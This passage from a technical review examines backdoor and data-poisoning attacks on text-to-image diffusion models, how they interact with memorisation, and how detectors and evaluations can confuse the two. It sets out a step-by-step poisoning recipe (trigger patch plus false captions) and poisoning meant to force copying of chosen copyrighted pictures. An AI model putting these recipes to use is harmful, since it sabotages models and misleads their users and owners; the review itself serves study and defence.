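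Some researchers deliberately cause memorisation to catch people who train on a dataset without permission. *EnTruth* (Ren, Cui and colleagues, 2024) adds a small set of pictures that share one region, such as the surroundings of a billboard, but differ elsewhere. Each caption begins with a made-up token. A model trained on the dataset reproduces the shared region when a prompt contains the token, so it has both a memorised template and a backdoor. *Memory Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks* (Luzon, Amit and colleagues, 2024) builds a similar combination into image classifiers and a language model.

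Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DIAGNOSIS*, mark a dataset's images with a warp that people can hardly see. In one version they also add the trigger word "tq" to the captions of the marked images. They call the result injected memorisation and define its strength as

$$\alpha=\Pr\big[M(\eta(i))\in O_S\big]$$

where $\eta$ adds the trigger to prompt $i$, $M$ generates the image and $O_S$ is the set of images with the warp. This is an ASR under another name. The average strength was 91.2% for models fine-tuned on marked data and 5.1% for models fine-tuned without it. The second figure is the clean-model control that BackdoorDM's success rates lack.

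### Detectors that could confuse the two

Backdoor and memorisation detectors rely on similar signals. *UFID* (2024) detects backdoors by looking for a loss of variety, which memorised prompts also cause. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (2024) uses attention to detect memorised prompts. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) uses changes in attention during generation to detect triggers, and *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) rescales the attention and measures how much the response differs from the response to clean prompts.

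Researchers have tested the two groups of detectors separately. Wen et al., Huang et al. and Lian et al. all compared memorised prompts with ordinary ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of a memorisation detector on a backdoored model, so the overlap is an inference from how the detectors work.

The inference is fairly safe when a trigger in the prompt always produces one fixed image. Such a trigger should change the network's prediction a lot, and Wen and colleagues' score measures that change. The inference is much weaker for a backdoor that replaces a dog with a cat, because the picture still varies with the starting noise. The score can't detect a trigger in the starting noise of a model that takes no prompts.

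The opposite mistake, taking memorisation for a backdoor, is also likely. A detector that tests for a loss of variety should flag a memorised prompt in a clean model, and an auditor might then mistake a product photograph duplicated many times in the training data for evidence of sabotage.

### Garbage trucks with a trigger

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, studied backdoors and copying in the same kind of model. They followed BadNets, an early backdoor attack on image classifiers, which alters only the training data:

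1. Choose a target class, such as garbage trucks.
2. Add a trigger, such as a small black-and-white square, to some images from the other classes.
3. Change the captions of those images to "A photo of a garbage truck".
4. Train in the usual way.

The cue is the ordinary prompt "A photo of a garbage truck". Users don't type the trigger into the prompt, and no genuine picture of a garbage truck contains it.

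Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet categories, with a poisoning ratio of 10%. They generated 1,000 images from the target prompt and used classifiers to sort them by subject and by whether the trigger was present.

| | Not a garbage truck | Garbage truck |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | 54.0% | 19.4% |
| Trigger absent | about 0.5% | 26.1% |

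The 54% resemble the poisoned training images. The 19.4% are more surprising because no training image showed a garbage truck with the trigger. They can't be exact copies, so the model must have learned the trigger as a separate element that it can add to other images.

Two further experiments by Pan and colleagues show that the false captions cause the wrong subjects, but that the model can reproduce the trigger without them. When they changed the captions without adding the trigger, the model still drew wrong subjects, but the trigger never appeared. When they added the trigger to correctly captioned images, it appeared in the output and all the subjects were right.

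### Is 73.4% a lot?

Altogether, 73.4% of the images had the trigger. Pan and colleagues call this increase trigger amplification, and at one point they compare the 73.4% with the poisoning ratio of 10%, which makes the increase look sevenfold. But the poisoned images all have the same caption, so they make up far more than 10% of the images with that caption. Pan and colleagues give a formula for this share, which they use as the baseline in their charts:

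$$p_t=\frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt}+N_t}$$

Here $p$ is the poisoning ratio, and $N_t$ and $N_{nt}$ are the numbers of images in the target class and in all other classes. With ten classes of 1,000 images and a ratio of 10%, the garbage truck caption has 1,000 genuine images and 900 poisoned ones, so 47% of the training images with that caption already have the trigger. Elsewhere, Pan and colleagues define $p$ as a share of the whole training set, which gives 1,000 poisoned images and a baseline of 50%. The real increase is from about half to 73.4%, a factor of about 1.5.

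The next table applies both definitions to their other results, assuming classes of equal size. Caltech15 contains photographs in 15 categories. The last two rows come from a small set of cat and dog images, with a patch as the trigger.

| Dataset | Poisoning ratio | Training images with the target caption that have the trigger | Generated images that have the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% to 33% | 50.2% |
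| ImageNette | 10% | 47% to 50% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% to 43% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% to 60% | 94.0% |
| Cats and dogs | 10% | 9% to 17% | 24.8% |
| Cats and dogs | 50% | 33% to 50% | 76.0% |

The trigger is more common in the generated images every time, so amplification still appears in the fairer comparison. On ImageNette at 10%, most of the increase comes from garbage trucks that acquired the trigger. The share of wrong subjects is 54.5%, only a little above the 47% to 50% in the training data.

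Pan and colleagues also describe a "phase transition" in which most generated images with the trigger show the right subject at a poisoning ratio of 1% but the wrong one at 10%. This is less surprising given the baseline, since the share of falsely captioned images under the target prompt rises from 8% or 9% to about half.

Classifier-free guidance probably causes part of the amplification. Guidance exaggerates the features that distinguish a prompt from no prompt, and the trigger is one of these features because it occurs under only one prompt. Pan and colleagues found that stronger guidance increased the amplification, especially at a poisoning ratio of 10%.

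The version of *DIAGNOSIS* without a trigger word showed no noticeable amplification. When 50% of the training images had the warp, it appeared in 38% of the generated images, and when 20% had it, it appeared in 14%. Each percentage for generated images comes from only 50 images, so 38% is not clearly different from 50%, but a rise like the one on Caltech15 would have been obvious. The marked images were not tied to any one prompt, so guidance had little to amplify. The warp is also much fainter than a black-and-white square, which may matter just as much.

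With the trigger word "tq", marking 2% of the dataset put the warp in 92% of the triggered images. Every training caption with "tq" belonged to a marked image, so the baseline is 100% and the 92% rate isn't amplification either.

### FID and poison detection

FID barely moved at a poisoning ratio of 10%. On ImageNette it was 22.91 for the clean model, and 22.88 and 22.94 for models poisoned with two different triggers. But Pan and colleagues measured it on prompts for the other classes, which leaves out the images with the trigger. The steady FID shows that the poisoned models still generated those other classes about as well as the clean model did.

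Amplification may also help people who want to find poisoned data. Pan and colleagues took three detectors designed to find poisoned images in a classifier's training set, and ran each on the training images and then on the same number of generated images. The AUC was higher on the generated images in all 54 comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.252. These are the results for ImageNette at a poisoning ratio of 10%, where the faint trigger is a cartoon cat blended into the whole picture:

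| Detector | Square trigger, training images | Square trigger, generated images | Faint trigger, training images | Faint trigger, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Distillation | 0.948 | 0.983 | 0.584 | 0.723 |
| STRIP | 0.874 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.971 |
| FCT | 0.925 | 0.947 | 0.702 | 0.799 |

Pan and colleagues attribute the gain to the larger number of images with the trigger. That can't be the whole explanation, because AUC doesn't depend on how many positives there are. The generated images may show the trigger more clearly than the training images do, or may be less varied.

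### Poisoning duplicated images

Pan and colleagues also tested whether poisoning and memorisation reinforce each other. They poisoned random images for one model and images with near-duplicates in the training set for another. They plotted SSCD similarity for the 200 generated images that most closely matched a training image. Poisoning the duplicated images raised the similarities from below 0.3 to much higher values. They say that pairs at 0.3 already look strikingly alike, although most researchers require at least 0.5 to call an image a probable copy.

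They conclude that adding the trigger to duplicated images makes the model copy them more, but duplication alone could explain the result. Poisoning gives an image the target caption, and they generated the images from the target prompt. In the second model's training data, that prompt was therefore paired with many duplicated images, while in the first's it was paired with mostly unduplicated ones. Models copy duplicated images more often even without a trigger. When Ren and colleagues repeated one picture 32 times in a set of 20,000, with no trigger, the generated images came to resemble it much faster than they did unrepeated pictures.

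To separate the two explanations, an evaluator would have to give the duplicates the target caption without adding the trigger, then measure SSCD again. Pan and colleagues changed the captions this way, but they report only that wrong subjects became more common.

Poisoning duplicates also increased the share of generated images with the trigger:

| Dataset and poisoning ratio | Random images poisoned | Duplicated images poisoned |
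|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 50.2% | 56.1% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 90.4% | 94.3% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 94.0% | 99.0% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise the increase in images with both the trigger and a wrong subject, but with 1,000 images per model, none of the four increases exceeds two standard errors. The totals in the table are better evidence because three of the four rise by more than 2.5 standard errors. Training each model again with different random seeds would show whether the increases are larger than the usual variation between runs.

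### A retest with longer captions

In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues retested Pan and colleagues' method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and got far worse results. The table compares Pan and colleagues' method with BadT2I's patch attack, which changes the training objective as well as the data.

| Measure | Pan and colleagues' method | BadT2I, patch |
|---|---|---|
| ASR, GPT-4o | 34.1% | 99.6% |
| Preservation rate | 25.7% | 89.7% |
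| Accuracy without trigger | 19.5% | 84.5% |
| FID | 105.2 | 21.3 |

Lin and colleagues suggest that the poor performance is due to the prompts. Pan and colleagues used the template "A photo of a" followed by a class name, while BackdoorDM uses detailed COCO captions. Pan and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise their trigger, whereas Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge. BackdoorDM's FID of 105.2 is not comparable with Pan and colleagues' 22.9 because the prompts and real images were different.

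The retested model scored 19.5% on ordinary captions, so it could hardly follow them. Harder prompts can't explain this, because BadT2I's model scored 84.5% on the same test. Lin and colleagues used 850 poisoned images, about 10% of ImageNette's non-target pictures, so they probably fine-tuned on that dataset. Fine-tuning for too long on ten categories with ten short captions could easily ruin a model's response to anything else. Pan and colleagues stopped after 50 passes and warn that more training may degrade ordinary images. BackdoorDM lists the training settings for its other attacks but not for this one. Fine-tuning a clean model in the same way would show whether the poisoning or the fine-tuning did the damage.

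The ASR is also hard to interpret. BackdoorDM normally inserts a trigger into a caption, but the cue in Pan and colleagues' attack is the target prompt itself, and few COCO captions mention a garbage truck. If the test captions lacked the target class, 34.1% is the rate at which the trigger leaks into unrelated prompts, which would be high. If they included it, the attack mostly failed. The retest gives some reason to doubt that the attack works with detailed captions, but it isn't evidence against amplification with the short prompts that Pan and colleagues used.

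### Poisoning that leads to copying

Poisoned data can also make a model copy a picture the attacker chose. In *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this with copyrighted pictures that were not in the fine-tuning data. They counted a generated image as a success if its SSCD similarity to the chosen picture was above 0.5. For each picture, they generated 100 images from one prompt, and they averaged the success rate over 20 pictures.

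That cut-off was loose for one of the datasets, a collection of Pokémon drawings. The average similarity between a drawing and its closest match among the other, clean drawings was 0.486, so some unpoisoned drawings must come close to the cut-off or pass it. A success rate on such data means little unless it is compared with the rate for a clean model given the same prompts.

Wang, Shen and colleagues also recorded how many passes through the data it took for at least one of nine images to succeed. If each image has a 10% chance of success, at least one of nine will succeed 61% of the time, so this measure shows when copying becomes possible, which may be long before it is common.

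A search of the fine-tuning data would miss these copies, because the protected picture isn't in it. On average, even the most similar poisoned image scored below 0.5 for similarity to that picture. The evaluator has to know which protected picture to check and compare the output with it directly.

*CopyrightShield* (2024) looks for the cause with data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. In models attacked in this way, poisoned examples had much higher scores than clean ones. But a clean image that the model memorised because it was duplicated would probably have a high score too. Attribution can identify the responsible images, but somebody then has to find out how they got into the dataset.

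### Controls that separate the causes

An evaluator who controls the training can vary poisoning and duplication independently:

1. Choose a set of images with distinct captions. At random, let half of them occur once in the training set and the other half 50 times.
2. Train a clean model on this set.
3. Train a second model from the same starting weights, with the same images, the same number of copies and the same number of steps, but with a trigger word added to the captions of the chosen images.
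4. Prompt both models with the original captions, with and without the trigger.
5. Measure the share of generated images that copy the chosen image.

Both models need the same number of copies of the target image because a backdoor with a fixed target repeats that image in every poisoned example. In a training set the size of CIFAR-10's, a poisoning ratio of 10% means 5,000 copies. A comparison with a model that had never seen the target could not separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of repetition.

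| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Duplicated and unique images, clean model, no trigger | Ordinary memorisation caused by repetition |
| Trigger and no trigger, clean model | The effect of an unfamiliar word on any model |
| Trigger and no trigger, poisoned model | How far copying depends on the trigger, including the effect of an unfamiliar word |
| Poisoned and clean model, no trigger | Side effects of poisoning on ordinary prompts |
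| Poisoned and clean model, with trigger | The total effect of poisoning on triggered prompts |

The effect of the backdoor itself is a difference between two differences. If $P$ and $C$ are the copying rates of the poisoned and clean models,

$$B=(P_{\text{trigger}}-P_{\text{no trigger}})-(C_{\text{trigger}}-C_{\text{no trigger}})$$

Suppose the poisoned model copies duplicated images 90% of the time with the trigger and 30% without it, while the clean model copies them 32% of the time with the trigger and 35% without it. The backdoor then accounts for (90 − 30) − (32 − 35) = 63 percentage points, and the clean model's 35% is ordinary memorisation. If the same calculation for unique images gives 39 points, duplication has strengthened the backdoor by 24 points. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the model copied when they changed only the captions, so this last figure can't be calculated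 from their results on duplicates.

Putting the trigger into unrelated captions would show whether the trigger is enough to reproduce the image. If the image appears only with its own caption, the trigger may just be part of a memorised prompt.

A backdoor with two triggers, such as a word and a pattern in an input image, needs testing with each trigger alone and with both together. *When One Modality Rules Them All* (2026) points out that evaluations usually report only the success rate with both, which can't show whether one trigger accounts for all of the success. For attacks like Pan and colleagues', the equivalent test is to train one model with only the false captions and another with only the trigger, as they did.

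An evaluator could also use these models to do the missing test of memorisation detectors. They would run a detector on prompts for duplicated training images in the clean model and on triggered prompts in the poisoned one, using only prompts that produce copies. If the scores are equally high, the detector responds to any cue that determines the image, so a high score is not evidence of an attack.
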